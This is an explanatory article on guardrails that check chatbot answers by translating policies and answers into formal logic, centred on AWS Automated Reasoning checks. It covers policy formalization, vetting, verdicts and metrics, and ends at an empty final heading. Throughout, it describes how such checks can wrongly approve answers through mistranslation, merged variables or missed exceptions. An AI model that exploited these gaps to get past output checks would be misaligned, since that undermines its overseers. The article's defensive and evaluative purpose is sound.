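# Guardrails that check language model output by translating it into formal logic

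## What is a guardrail that checks text with formal logic?

A guardrail is a component outside a language model that checks the model's input or output and can pass the text, block it or send it back for revision. Companies put guardrails around chatbots because a language model's answers are not guaranteed to be true, harmless or in line with company rules. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) treats the guardrail as a filter that runs after the model has written its answer and either releases or suppresses it.

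Several kinds of guardrail are in common use. The crudest is a word list, which blocks any text that contains a forbidden term. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to give each text a risk score, and the guardrail blocks texts that score above a threshold. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that receives the rules in its prompt and decides directly whether a text complies. LLM judges typically run five to ten times slower than classifiers, according to Kuamr and colleagues, whose employer, Enkrypt AI, sells guardrails. A logic check translates the rules and the text into formulas, and a program called a solver works out whether the text follows from the rules.

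Logic checks are meant for cases where the rules are already written down, such as refund conditions, a staff handbook or the terms of a loan. A set of such rules in ordinary language is called a policy. The best documented system is Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a service from Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, which An, Bayless and colleagues published at the 2026 conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV), makes the case for it. They argue that an LLM judge is prone to the same inaccuracies as the model it checks, while policy documents already consist of rule-like statements that translate well into logic.

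### What the solver works out

Take a shop with a three-line refund policy:

1. We refund an item if the customer returns it within 30 days and has the receipt.
2. We do not refund an item after 30 days.
3. Within 30 days but without a receipt, the manager decides.

To put this into logic one first needs variables, which are named blanks that each take a value of a fixed type. Four will do here. The variable *days* is a number, the days since purchase. The other three are each either true or false: *receipt* (the customer has the receipt), *agrees* (the manager agrees to a refund) and *refund* (the shop owes a refund). The policy then becomes three rules over these variables, where the single arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right" and the double arrow means "both sides are true or both are false":

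1. (days ≤ 30 and receipt) → refund
2. days > 30 → not refund
3. (days ≤ 30 and not receipt) → (refund ↔ agrees)

A set of formulas is satisfiable if at least one choice of values makes all of them true together. The three rules are satisfiable because they are all true when *days* is 12, *receipt* is true, *agrees* is false and *refund* is true.

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer, "You bought the kettle 12 days ago and have the receipt, so you get a refund." The claim's premises are the facts it assumes (days = 12, receipt), and its conclusion is what the chatbot says follows from them (refund). The rules and premises entail the conclusion if the conclusion is true for every choice of values that makes the rules and premises true. Logicians write this as M ∧ P ⊨ C, where M is the rules, P is the premises, C is the conclusion and ∧ means "and".

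Checking every choice of values would take forever, since *days* can be any number. The usual method instead adds the opposite of the conclusion, "not refund", to the rules and premises and tests whether the whole collection is satisfiable. In the kettle case it is not, because rule 1 requires a refund and the added formula forbids one. The conclusion therefore holds in every situation where the rules and premises hold, which is what entailment means.

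If the 12 days were 45, the claim would contradict the policy, because rule 2 would force "not refund". The rules and premises would then entail the opposite of what the chatbot said.

The case that people tend to wave through is the one where the chatbot leaves something out: "You bought the kettle 12 days ago, so you get a refund." That sounds right, and it may well be right. But the premises leave the receipt open, and a solver can produce two situations that both fit the policy. In one the customer has the receipt and gets the money; in the other there is no receipt, the manager refuses, and there is no refund. The claim is consistent with the rules without following from them. ARc returns the verdict Valid for an entailed claim, Invalid for a contradicted one and Satisfiable for this in-between case. (The last label can confuse, because a valid claim is ordinarily satisfiable too. In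 ARc it means "possible, but not established".)

Most of these systems use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. SMT extends an older and simpler problem, SAT, which concerns formulas built only from true-or-false variables, to numbers and other kinds of data. The "theory" fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤, so the solver can rule out "days = 12" together with "days > 30" without trying out values. The best known SMT solver is Z3, from Microsoft. Unlike a language model's output, a result of "unsatisfiable" is exact and means that the given formulas have no solution. A solver can run out of time on hard formulas, in which case it gives no result.

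### Two translations

This checking requires formulas, but policies and chatbot answers are written in ordinary language. Researchers call the automatic translation of ordinary language into logic autoformalization. Weng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace the term to mathematics, where the aim is to turn informal statements and proofs into a form that a computer can check line by line. They also describe a newer use, which is to translate the ambiguous prose that language models produce into a form that can be strictly verified.

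A logic guardrail like ARc translates text into logic in two stages. Before customers use the chatbot, a language model translates the policy into a policy model, which consists of typed variables, each with a plain-language description, and rules over those variables. Experts can then correct the policy model, a step called vetting. Later, each time the chatbot produces an answer, language models use the same variables to translate it into premises and conclusions, and the solver checks the result against the rules.

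The solver is exact only about the translated text, so the guardrail can approve a wrong answer if the translation is wrong. Suppose the chatbot writes, on 20 December, "You bought the kettle last month and have the receipt, so you get a refund," and the translating model renders "last month" as days ≤ 30. The solver will correctly find that the rules entail a refund. But if the customer bought the kettle on 5 November, 45 days earlier, the shop doesn't owe one.

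### Counting the mistakes

A wrong answer that gets through like this is a false approval, which means the guardrail passes a text as valid even though the text breaks the policy or does not follow from it. The rate of false approvals depends on which total they are divided by, and the choice can make the same guardrail look excellent or poor. The following example uses 100 invented decisions.

| | Guardrail approves | Guardrail does not approve | Total |
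|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from the policy | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Answer does not follow from the policy | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The next table gives the standard measures calculated from these counts. Its last column gives the same measures for a second guardrail, which checks the same 100 answers and approves none of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Guardrail above | Guardrail that approves nothing |
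|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − false approvals ÷ all decisions | 1 − 2/100 = 98% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | false approvals ÷ answers that do not follow | 2/40 = 5% | 0% |
| Precision | correct approvals ÷ all approvals | 18/20 = 90% | undefined (0/0) |
| Recall | correct approvals ÷ answers that follow | 18/60 = 30% | 0% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all decisions | 56/100 = 56% | 40% |
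| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 45% | 0% by convention |

An and colleagues use "soundness" to mean a percentage, and their target is at least 99%. The term is stricter in logic, where a proof system is sound only if it never proves anything that does not follow. An and colleagues considered using precision as their headline figure. Precision measures how far an approval can be trusted once it is given. They decided against it because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and, they report, care more about how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval.

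The measure has two weaknesses. The first is that a useless guardrail that blocks everything gets a perfect score, as the last column shows. An and colleagues concede that their measure "rewards abstention", so they also report recall.

The second weakness is that soundness depends on how often the chatbot gives bad answers. The share of false approvals among all decisions equals the false-positive rate times the share of answers that do not follow from the policy, which in the example is 5% × 40% = 2%. If the same guardrail checked a better chatbot, with only 10% bad answers, the share of false approvals would fall to 0.5%. Soundness would rise from 98% to 99.5% although the guardrail had not improved. A soundness figure therefore does not apply to a collection of answers with a different proportion of bad ones. The false-positive rate does not depend on that proportion, so it is the better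 measure of how the guardrail handles bad answers.

Papers on guardrails use "false positive" in two opposite senses. In the ARc paper, a "positive" is an approval, so a false positive is a bad text that the guardrail approved. Kumar and colleagues use the term for a harmless text that the filter blocked, as is common in content moderation. Calling the first kind of error a "false approval" avoids the ambiguity.

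### From puzzles to policies

Researchers paired language models with solvers before the idea was used in guardrails. In May 2023, two university groups published systems that did this for logic puzzles and similar reasoning problems. One of them, *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), had a language model translate the whole problem, including the question, into one of four formal languages, chosen by problem type. A solver for that language then worked out the answer. If the solver stopped with an error message, the system sent the message back to the language model, which tried to repair its formulas. Across five sets of test problems, Logic-LM improved on plain prompting by 39.2% on average, and by 18.4% on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step.

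*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a single solver, Z3, for nearly everything. Earlier methods had asked the model for a program that set out the steps to the answer, and models often got the steps wrong. SatLM asks the model only to describe the problem as a set of constraints, and leaves both the planning and the execution to the solver. On puzzles from the US law school admission test, it got 35.0% right, against 23.5% for chain-of-thought prompting of the same model, code-davinci-002. Later models have long since overtaken that early OpenAI model, but SatLM's design has lasted. The design is useful for guardrails because the solver detects when the constraints conflict (x = y + 1 and y = x + 1) or allow several answers (x = y + 1 and x > 0), so the system can decline to answer instead of guessing.

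Pan and colleagues guarantee faithful reasoning only if the translation of the problem is correct, and Ye and colleagues guarantee only that the answer is correct relative to the specification the model wrote. Neither guarantee covers a mistake in translation, as in the example of the kettle bought "last month."

These systems gave people no occasion to review the formulas, because the language model wrote the background facts and the question together for each puzzle and started over on the next. ARc separates the policy from the query, which An and colleagues present as the main difference from the earlier work. Because the policy model exists before the first question arrives, people can read, test and correct it, and every later answer benefits from that work.

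The separation also has drawbacks. A bad rule in a policy model can distort the verdict on every answer it applies to until somebody notices, whereas a bad translation in Logic-LM affected only one puzzle. The vocabulary is also fixed in advance. If the shop's policy model has no variable for gift vouchers, even a sensible sentence about them can't be translated.

AWS already used automated reasoning in its cloud, for instance to determine who can access a customer's resources, before it applied the technique to chatbots. It opened ARc to selected customers on 3 December 2024. The announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. That claim is too strong, because the proof is about the formulas. AWS made ARc generally available on 6 August 2025, in six regions of the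 US and Europe. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses but did not define accuracy. The 99% in the research paper is soundness, which can differ greatly from accuracy, as in the invented guardrail above, which has 98% soundness and 56% accuracy. The paper first appeared on 12 November 2025, in a version by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) under the same title, and was published at CAV in 2026.

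In December 2026 AWS extended the approach from checking a model's text to checking its actions. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new service, still in preview, checks AI agents' tool calls, which are requests to other software to carry out an action, and blocks those that violate an approved policy. A language model drafts the rules from a company's documents and logs, automated reasoning flags rules that conflict, and staff approve the result before it takes effect. A tool call is usually a structured request with named fields, such as an amount and an account number, so it contains much less ordinary language to translate than a chatbot's answer.

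## How is a written policy turned into logical rules?

ARc's Policy Model Creator splits the document into passages, uses a language model to translate each one into logic, repairs malformed formulas, and joins the results into one policy model. People can then correct this draft. An and colleagues chose to translate passage by passage because language models reason less reliably over long texts with a lot of irrelevant material. The drawback is that when the model translates a rule on page 2, its input doesn't include an exception to it on page 9.

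### From passages to formulas

The language model goes through the policy one passage at a time and picks out the statements that are clear enough to formalize. It writes them in SMT-LIB, the standard text format for SMT solvers, which puts each operator before the things it applies to. The first rule of the shop's refund policy would read `(=> (and (<= days 30) receipt) refund)`.

For each statement, the model can declare types, variables and rules. A variable can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, or one of a list of named values. For example, a type of leave could be parental, medical or bereavement. The rules cannot contain "for every" or "there exists", because An and colleagues found that policy documents rarely need them. A condition such as "every passenger on the booking agrees" therefore has to become a single true-or-false variable.

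Sometimes the model writes a formula that the solver can't read. The Creator then sends the formula back with the error message and the model tries again, much as in Logic-LM. This loop catches only errors of form. If the model writes days ≥ 30 where the policy means days ≤ 30, the solver accepts the formula because it is well-formed SMT-LIB.

It is easy to make small mistakes when translating a policy into rules. A code example in AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* has a comment granting parental leave to full-time employees with "12+ months", but the rule beneath it requires *tenureMonths* > 12, which excludes an employee with exactly 12 months.

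Well-formed rules can also give a variable the wrong type. AWS gives the example of a variable for the kind of customer, with the values veteran and teacher. Since the variable can take only one value, the policy model cannot represent a veteran who teaches. Two true-or-false variables would solve this. Another common fault is a rule that states a conclusion without its condition. If *eligibleForParentalLeave* is a rule by itself, everyone is eligible, and any text that mentions an ineligible employee contradicts the policy model.

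### Joining the passages

Two passages often use different words for the same thing, so the Creator looks for variables to merge. It turns the text of each variable into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups variables whose lists have high cosine similarity, meaning they point in nearly the same direction. Each group becomes one variable. If two variables share a name but end up in different groups, the Creator renames them. It then updates the rules and drops any that have become exact duplicates.

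Variables with similar wording don't always mean the same thing. For example, merging "days since purchase" with "days since delivery" would change a deadline.

Failing to merge variables that mean the same thing can do as much damage. Suppose a later page of the shop's policy adds, "We refund faulty items up to 60 days after the sale," and the model creates a new variable, *daysSinceSale*, which the Creator does not merge with *days*. A chatbot then tells a customer that a faulty kettle bought 45 days ago qualifies for a refund. That answer is valid if its translation uses *daysSinceSale*, because the new rule requires a refund, but invalid if it uses *days*, because the old rule forbids refunds after 30 days.

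Merging the two variables exposes a contradiction between the old rule and the new one for every faulty item between 31 and 60 days old. The shop meant the new rule as an exception to the old one, but the formulas don't encode that.

If the model overlooks a statement altogether, the policy model may lack a variable that later answers need, as with the gift vouchers.

### Vetting

An and colleagues provide three ways to find such faults before the policy model goes into use.

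The first is a linter, a program that scans for suspicious patterns. It looks for variables and types that no rule uses, rules that contradict each other, and groups of rules that share no variables with other groups. Separate groups may be harmless, as when one covers parental leave and another covers travel expenses, but they can also mean that a variable linking two related rules is missing.

The second is to read the rules. Experts can read the SMT-LIB, and everyone else can read structured English, which ARc produces by filling in fixed "if ... then ..." templates. A language model would write smoother sentences but could misstate the rule the reviewer is checking. Reviewers can comment in ordinary language, and a language model then revises the rules.

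AWS has since made it easier to compare the rules with the original text. In February, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced links back to the source. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the accompanying fidelity report, which breaks the document into single statements and lists the rules and variables based on each, so reviewers can look for omissions among the statements that have no rule. The report also gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for how much of the document the policy model covers and one for how faithfully the rules represent it.

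The third way is to write a test consisting of a question, an answer and the expected verdict. In an example from AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, an employee who has worked full-time for two years asks whether they can take parental leave, the chatbot answers yes, and the expected verdict is Valid. If the test fails, the rule may be wrong, or the language model may have translated "2 years" as *tenureMonths* = 2 instead of 24. Someone has to read the translation to find out which.

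The solver can also generate tests. It searches for values that satisfy all the rules, and a reviewer decides whether the resulting situation could really occur. AWS gives the example of a full-time employee with 3 months of service who is eligible for parental leave, under a policy that requires 12. The solver can produce this employee because the rule makes people with enough service eligible but doesn't make anyone else ineligible. A human reader takes "employees with 12 months of service are eligible" to exclude everyone else, but in logic that exclusion needs a second rule.

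When a test of this kind fails, the fault must lie in the policy model. No language model translated a question or an answer, because the test began as values for the variables, and the solver's result for those values is exact. If the result is wrong for the real policy, the rules or variables are wrong. (This assumes that the reviewer knows the policy and has understood what the variables mean.)

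The scenarios that AWS describes show situations that the rules allow, so they are good for finding rules that are too loose. But the solver will never generate a situation that the rules wrongly exclude, so the scenarios don't reveal rules that are too strict.

### The Ryanair refund policy

An and colleagues measured the effect of vetting on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. They made one policy model with the Creator alone and another that people spent several person-hours revising. They tested both on 62 items, drawn equally from sentences copied out of the policy, question-and-answer pairs written by a language model, and pairs written by three people. An and colleagues decided the correct labels by hand.

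| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Valid items approved (of 44) | 11 | 20 |
| Other items wrongly approved (of 18) | 2 | 0 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Precision | 84.6% | 100% |
| Recall | 25% | 45.5% |

(The paper also gives a false-positive rate of 8.7% before vetting, but its own counts, 2 out of 18, make 11.1%.)

Two answers account for the improvement in soundness. A guardrail with a true soundness of 95.3% would get through 62 items without a false approval about one time in twenty, so the perfect score can't establish that the vetted model meets the 99% target. The vetters had also run some of the tests while revising the rules. About a third of the items were held out, but An and colleagues do not give a separate score for them. The gain in recall is larger, at nine more correct approvals, though the vetted guardrail still failed to approve 24 of the 44 valid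 items.

What the vetters found is at least as informative as the scores. Near the start, Ryanair's policy states that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they did not travel. Later it lists special circumstances in which they do get one. The Creator turned these into separate rules, two of which were, in simplified notation:

1. (operated and not travelled) → not refund
2. reason = denied boarding → refund

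One test item concerned a passenger who did not travel because the airline refused to let them board. The answer was that the passenger could have a refund. ARc translated the premises as *operated*, *not travelled* and *reason = denied boarding*. Under those premises, rule 1 forbids a refund and rule 2 requires one, so ARc returned Impossible, its verdict for premises that conflict with the policy model, and displayed the two rules.

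This kind of error is hard to catch because each rule is a fair translation of its own sentence, so a reviewer who compares the rules with the document one by one will approve both. The rules are also satisfiable together, since both hold for any passenger who travelled and was never refused boarding. But together they imply that no airline ever refuses a passenger boarding and then flies without them, so the solver will never generate such a passenger as a scenario. The problem appeared only through an ordinary question and answer.

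The repair is to write the exception into the general rule:

(operated and not travelled and reason ≠ denied boarding) → not refund

Each further special circumstance in Ryanair's list needs the same treatment.

Another clause was ambiguous in the original. It tells passengers that they "may be entitled for a refund" if departure is at least five hours late, without making clear whether this applies only to those who decide not to travel. There are two candidate rules:

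- delay ≥ 5 → refund
- (delay ≥ 5 and not travelled) → refund

The two readings differ for a passenger who waits six hours and then flies. A solver can find this case, but only Ryanair can decide whether the passenger gets a refund. Under the second reading, the delay clause again conflicts with the general rule. If a passenger has gone home and the delayed flight eventually leaves, the delay clause grants a refund and the general rule denies it. The vetters found a similar gap in the bereavement provision, which covers a death before the day of travel but leaves open what happens if the death occurs that day.

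### Exceptions in Catala

Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding a rule can add conclusions but never withdraw one. Policies, however, usually state a general rule first and later add exceptions that withdraw parts of it. AWS tells its users that all rules apply at once and none takes priority, so users must write each exception into the conditions of the rule it limits.

A programming language designed for legislation can state a general rule and its exception separately. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents such a language and illustrates it with Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling one's home. A later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions. If these were written as two ordinary rules, "the cap is $250,000" and "if the couple qualifies, the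 cap is $500,000", they would contradict each other for every qualifying couple.

In Catala, the programmer marks the second definition with the keyword "exception". When the program runs, it tries the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses its value. If none applies, it uses the general definition. If two apply, the program stops with an error, because there is a mistake in either the code or the law. Exceptions can also have exceptions. Catala is based on prioritized default logic, in which a default conclusion holds unless something of higher priority overrides it.

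Ryanair's policy would fit this scheme well. "No refund if you did not travel" would be the general rule, and refused boarding would be one of several exceptions. Someone could add another exception without editing the general rule.

Catala is less suited to checking a chatbot's answers. A Catala program calculates a result from its inputs, and it stops if it needs a variable that has no value. Chatbot answers often leave facts open, like the missing receipt in the kettle example, and an SMT solver can still work out what follows from the facts that are given. The two approaches could be combined. A person would mark which rules are exceptions to which others, and a program could then write the longer conditions automatically, though ARc's policy model currently has no place for those marks.

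Merigoux and colleagues also rely much more on people. They recommend that a programmer and a lawyer translate the law together, with each paragraph of the statute directly above its code. The method is slow, but it makes their decisions explicit. For example, Section 121 requires the seller to have owned and lived in the home for periods adding up to two years. Catala has no built-in way to represent a year as a length of time, so the programmer must find out how many days count (730, under the tax regulations). The programmer and lawyer also have to establish that the periods of owning and living there need not overlap. When Merigoux and colleagues used this method for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation.

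Language models can also write Catala. *Closing the Loop* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, by now an old OpenAI model, produced syntactically valid code for French tax law 88.8% of the time. That figure measures only whether the code is well formed, which is easier to achieve than code that matches the law's meaning.

### Text that translates badly

An and colleagues say that, without human vetting, ARc has difficulty with numerical tables, cross-references, implicit assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends replacing tables with plain sentences. It also suggests using a strong language model to rewrite long or legalistic documents as if-then rules before uploading them. This adds a second unverified translation before the one into logic, and AWS warns that the rewriting model may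 invent rules or drop important exceptions.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) gives some evidence on which rules are hard to translate. It had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, turn the translations back into English, and formalize them again, to test whether the translations stayed the same. Twenty-six rules still failed with at least one model after every repair method. Some needed a concept that the fixed vocabulary lacked. Others had nested "and" and "or" conditions, which the models grouped differently on each attempt. The models sometimes reversed the meaning of exception clauses, and when a numerical limit depended on another fact, they often dropped the dependency.

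Amrollahi and colleagues translated each rule in isolation, but they think heavily cross-referenced rules probably need to go to the model together. That is hard to reconcile with splitting a document into passages, unless the splits follow the references instead of the page order.

Open-ended words are also hard to translate. If a shop accepts returns "within a reasonable time", there is no number to compare with *days*. Someone can pick a number, which changes the policy, or add a true-or-false variable, *reasonable*, that the language model sets each time it translates an answer. The solver's logic is then still correct, but its result depends on the language model's judgment of what is reasonable. AWS gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of a poor source rule for the same reason.

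Discretion can be handled when it produces a fact that someone can check. The shop's third rule leaves the decision to the manager, and the variable *agrees* records that decision. Where the law is unclear, other systems keep the alternative readings. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes one, s(LAW), which gives several answers, depending on how the ambiguity is resolved.

### Long policies and automatic repair

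To test the Creator on long text, An and colleagues ran it on a 274-page document with about 500 tokens (word fragments) per page. It produced 600 types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, and these counts grew smoothly with the length of the text. An and colleagues did not check whether the output was correct.

Reading every rule in the model once, at two minutes each, would take 49 hours and would probably miss contradictions like Ryanair's, which appear only when two rules are read together. A model of this size has more than a million pairs of rules, and nearly two million pairs of variables that might be duplicates. A solver can search for conflicts much faster than a person, but a person still has to decide which rule should take priority. An and colleagues accept that inspection becomes difficult with many interacting rules. Amrollahi and colleagues, whose vocabulary has close to 200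 predicates, already call checking by hand at scale impractical.

AWS discourages customers from uploading such documents to its commercial service. It limits each upload to 50,000 characters, roughly 25 of these pages, so the 274-page document would have to be split into about eleven pieces. AWS advises customers to start with one section, test it, and then merge in further sections one at a time. This is a sensible way to find faults, but an exception in the ninth piece can still make a rule from the second piece wrong, even if that rule passed its tests.

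AWS has also automated more of the vetting. *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) introduced tests that the system derives from the uploaded document. Seven months later, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a function that identifies the changes a policy model needs to pass the customer's tests. A second function rewrites variable descriptions and types to reduce ambiguous translations. However, a policy model could pass its tests and still depart from the document.

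Tax forms can be used to measure that risk because the correct result is known for every box. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models translate US tax forms and their instructions into programs. The models repaired the programs using one set of completed returns, and the researchers then scored the programs on returns that accountants had written separately. They compared self-debugging, in which the model revises the whole program, with their own method, in which it rewrites only the function for a box that came out wrong.

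For the 2025 forms, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 52.5% of the unseen returns completely right without repair, 85% with box-by-box repair and 95% with self-debugging. For the 2024 forms, self-debugging lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 from 100% to 86.3% and that of Opus 5.5 from 92.2% to 76.5%. Box-by-box repair left both models' no-repair scores unchanged, and it never did worse than no repair in the reported comparisons. Automatic repair can help a great deal, but a model that is free to change everything may break rules that were already correct. A company that lets the system rewrite its policy model would benefit from holding back some tests and reviewing every changed rule.

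The tests also covered exceptions poorly. For 2024, the returns that guided the repairs exercised 94.6% of the boxes but only 44% of the branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take. An exception in a refund policy is also a branch, and typical customer questions may never reach it.

Han and colleagues point out that tax forms are a favourable case. The forms are written for ordinary taxpayers, depend less on other documents than statutes do, and provide an intermediate result to check in each box. A staff handbook has no reference answers, so someone has to write the expected verdicts. Even good reference answers can contain errors. When Han and colleagues compared 50 of Opus 5.5's functions with the reference versions, they proved 43 equivalent and found seven that differed. Six of the differences were the model's mistakes. The seventh was an error in the reference version, which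 gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the tax instructions.

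## How is an answer checked against the rules?

ARc's second component, the Answer Verifier, checks answers. It translates the question and the answer into a list of pairs, each with a premise P and a conclusion C. In An and colleagues' example, the sentence "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise *totalAdmissionFund* ≥ 50 and the conclusion *isEntryAllowed*. A long answer can produce several pairs, and each gets its own verdict.

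Premises usually come from the question and conclusions from the answer, but the translating model can classify them differently. Software that calls the service can label a passage as the user's or the chatbot's. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, those labels only provide context, and the translation sorts the combined text into premises and conclusions. If the chatbot writes, "Since you work full-time, you can take parental leave," the full-time job can become a premise, which the solver assumes is true even if the employee never mentioned it.

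The translating model relies on the variables' plain-language descriptions to pick the right ones. AWS calls these descriptions "the single most important factor in translation accuracy". If the description of *tenureMonths* is just "How long the employee has worked", the model may not convert "2 years" to 24, or may not use the variable at all. AWS's improved description gives the unit, includes an instruction to convert years to months, and sets the value for new hires to 0.

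### Seven verdicts

ARc goes down the following list and returns the first verdict whose condition holds. M stands for the rules of the policy model, and ¬ means "not". The examples use the shop's refund policy, in which the manager decides on returns made within 30 days without a receipt.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | An answer with hundreds of connected claims |
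| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few of the translations agree (by default, all three must) | "They bought it last month, so they get a refund." |
| NoTranslations | The model cannot express the text in the policy model's variables | "We gift-wrap kettles for free." |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | "You bought it 40 days ago and we owe you a refund, so the manager must have agreed." |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | "You bought it 12 days ago without a receipt and the manager agreed, so you get no refund." |
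| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | "You bought it 12 days ago without a receipt and the manager refused, so you get no refund." |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P entails neither C nor ¬C | "You bought it 12 days ago without a receipt, so you get no refund." |

The top three verdicts mean that ARc has no usable translation to reason about. Difficult arithmetic can also cause a TooComplex verdict. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the solver may time out on non-linear arithmetic, such as exponents. ARc's logic lets rules multiply one variable by another, and no algorithm can decide every problem of that kind over whole numbers, so the solver needs a time limit.

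Three satisfiability tests are enough to separate the other four verdicts:

1. If M ∧ P has no solution, the verdict is Impossible.
2. If M ∧ P ∧ C has no solution, the verdict is Invalid.
3. If M ∧ P ∧ ¬C has no solution, the verdict is Valid.

If all three have solutions, the verdict is Satisfiable.

The test for Impossible has to come first because contradictory formulas entail everything. In the table's example, the premises are *days* = 40 and *refund*, which rule 2 forbids. No choice of values satisfies both the rules and the premises, so it is trivially true of every such choice that the manager agreed, and also that the manager refused. A guardrail that tested for Valid first would approve both answers. Formalized mathematics has the same problem, since a theorem with contradictory hypotheses is easy to prove but worthless. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a faulty translation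 of this kind that only a dedicated test for contradictory hypotheses caught.

An answer that looks wrong doesn't always get the Invalid verdict. In their prompt for LLM judges, An and colleagues give an example of an Invalid answer in which the chatbot tells someone with 3 months of service that they qualify for leave that requires a year. The solver would return Satisfiable for this answer unless the policy model also had a rule excluding people with shorter service. Neither verdict approves the answer, so the difference affects the feedback more than the safety of the guardrail.

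When an answer produces several pairs, AWS tells developers to use the worst verdict for the whole answer. AWS ranks the verdicts, from worst to best, as TranslationAmbiguous, Impossible, Invalid, Satisfiable and Valid, so one unsupported claim keeps an otherwise correct answer from counting as valid.

### A senior at the park gate

An and colleagues illustrate the checker with the admission rules of an invented park:

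- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, and any discount carries a flat $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission fee with credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in packs of five.
- If a visitor uses credits, the discount is at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor actually spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

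Without credits, the low-season price is $37.50. The senior discount lowers it to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75, which leaves the visitor 35 cents short.

With credits, the discount falls to 25%, which gives $28.125, and the processing fee brings the admission fee to $38.125. Half of that is about $19, so the visitor can use at most 15 credits. The following table shows the total for each number of packs.

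| Credits | Price of the credits | Rest of the fee in cash | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $32.50 | $3.25 | $35.75 |
| 5 | $3 | $33.125 | $3.6125 | $39.7375 |
| 10 | $6 | $28.125 | $3.4125 | $37.5375 |
| 15 | $9 | $23.125 | $3.2125 | $35.3375 |

Buying one or two packs makes the visit more expensive. Three packs bring the total to just under $35.34, and the visitor can get in with about six cents left.

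ARc translates the premises as a senior visitor, the low season and $35.40 in funds, and the conclusion as *not isEntryAllowed*. It returns Satisfiable with two scenarios, one with three packs of credits in which the visitor gets in and one with no credits in which they don't. Comparing the scenarios shows what the chatbot left out. (The published scenarios contain an oddity. The variable *finalAdmissionFee* is 38.125 in one, which is the fee before tax, and 35.75 in the other, which is the fee after tax. The arithmetic above supports the verdict anyway, but a person vetting the policy model should find out why.)

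One could go further than ARc and call the chatbot's answer wrong, because the visitor asked whether they *can* get in, and there is a way to do it. ARc's logic has no "there exists", so it can't directly express "some number of credits makes the visit affordable". Instead, ARc treats the number of credits as an open fact, like the missing receipt in the kettle example, and tests whether the conclusion holds for every possible number. As a result, the correct answer "Yes, you can visit" is also Satisfiable until the chatbot adds that the visitor must buy 15 credits.

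An and colleagues gave the same policy, question and answer to two Claude models from 2025, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and asked whether the answer was valid. Both said yes. They correctly calculated $35.75 and considered credits, but dismissed the credits because the discount would fall from 40% to 25%, without working out the total for any number of credits. This is one example, picked by the designers of a rival method, so it can't show how often language models make such mistakes as judges. Much stronger models have also appeared since.

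*Know Your Limits* (2026) provides broader evidence of this type of error, though. It tested language models on legal reasoning, where a conclusion could be entailed, contradicted or neutral (left open by the text). Models that judged the text directly rarely confused entailment with contradiction, but they often called neutral cases entailed, which suggests that they filled the gaps with their own assumptions. They made fewer of these mistakes when they reasoned over logical formulas instead of the text, but their answers still differed from the solver's.

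### What a Valid verdict proves

A Valid verdict means that C is true for every choice of values that makes M and P true. AWS's *CreateAutomatedReasoningPolicyTestCase*, a reference page for programmers, describes this result as "it is not possible for these claims to be false", given the policy and the premises. That description is correct only if "the policy", "the claims" and "the premises" mean the translated formulas. The proof also assumes the premises, whether or not they are true.

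Within those limits, anyone can check the proof, because ARc returns the rules that the solver used. An and colleagues point out that an independent theorem prover can confirm that these rules and the premises entail the conclusion. AWS advises customers to log the rules together with a scenario in which the claim is true, and calls the two "mathematically verifiable proof of validity". Only the rules help prove validity, because every Satisfiable claim also has a scenario in which it is true.

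### Which translation errors cause false approvals

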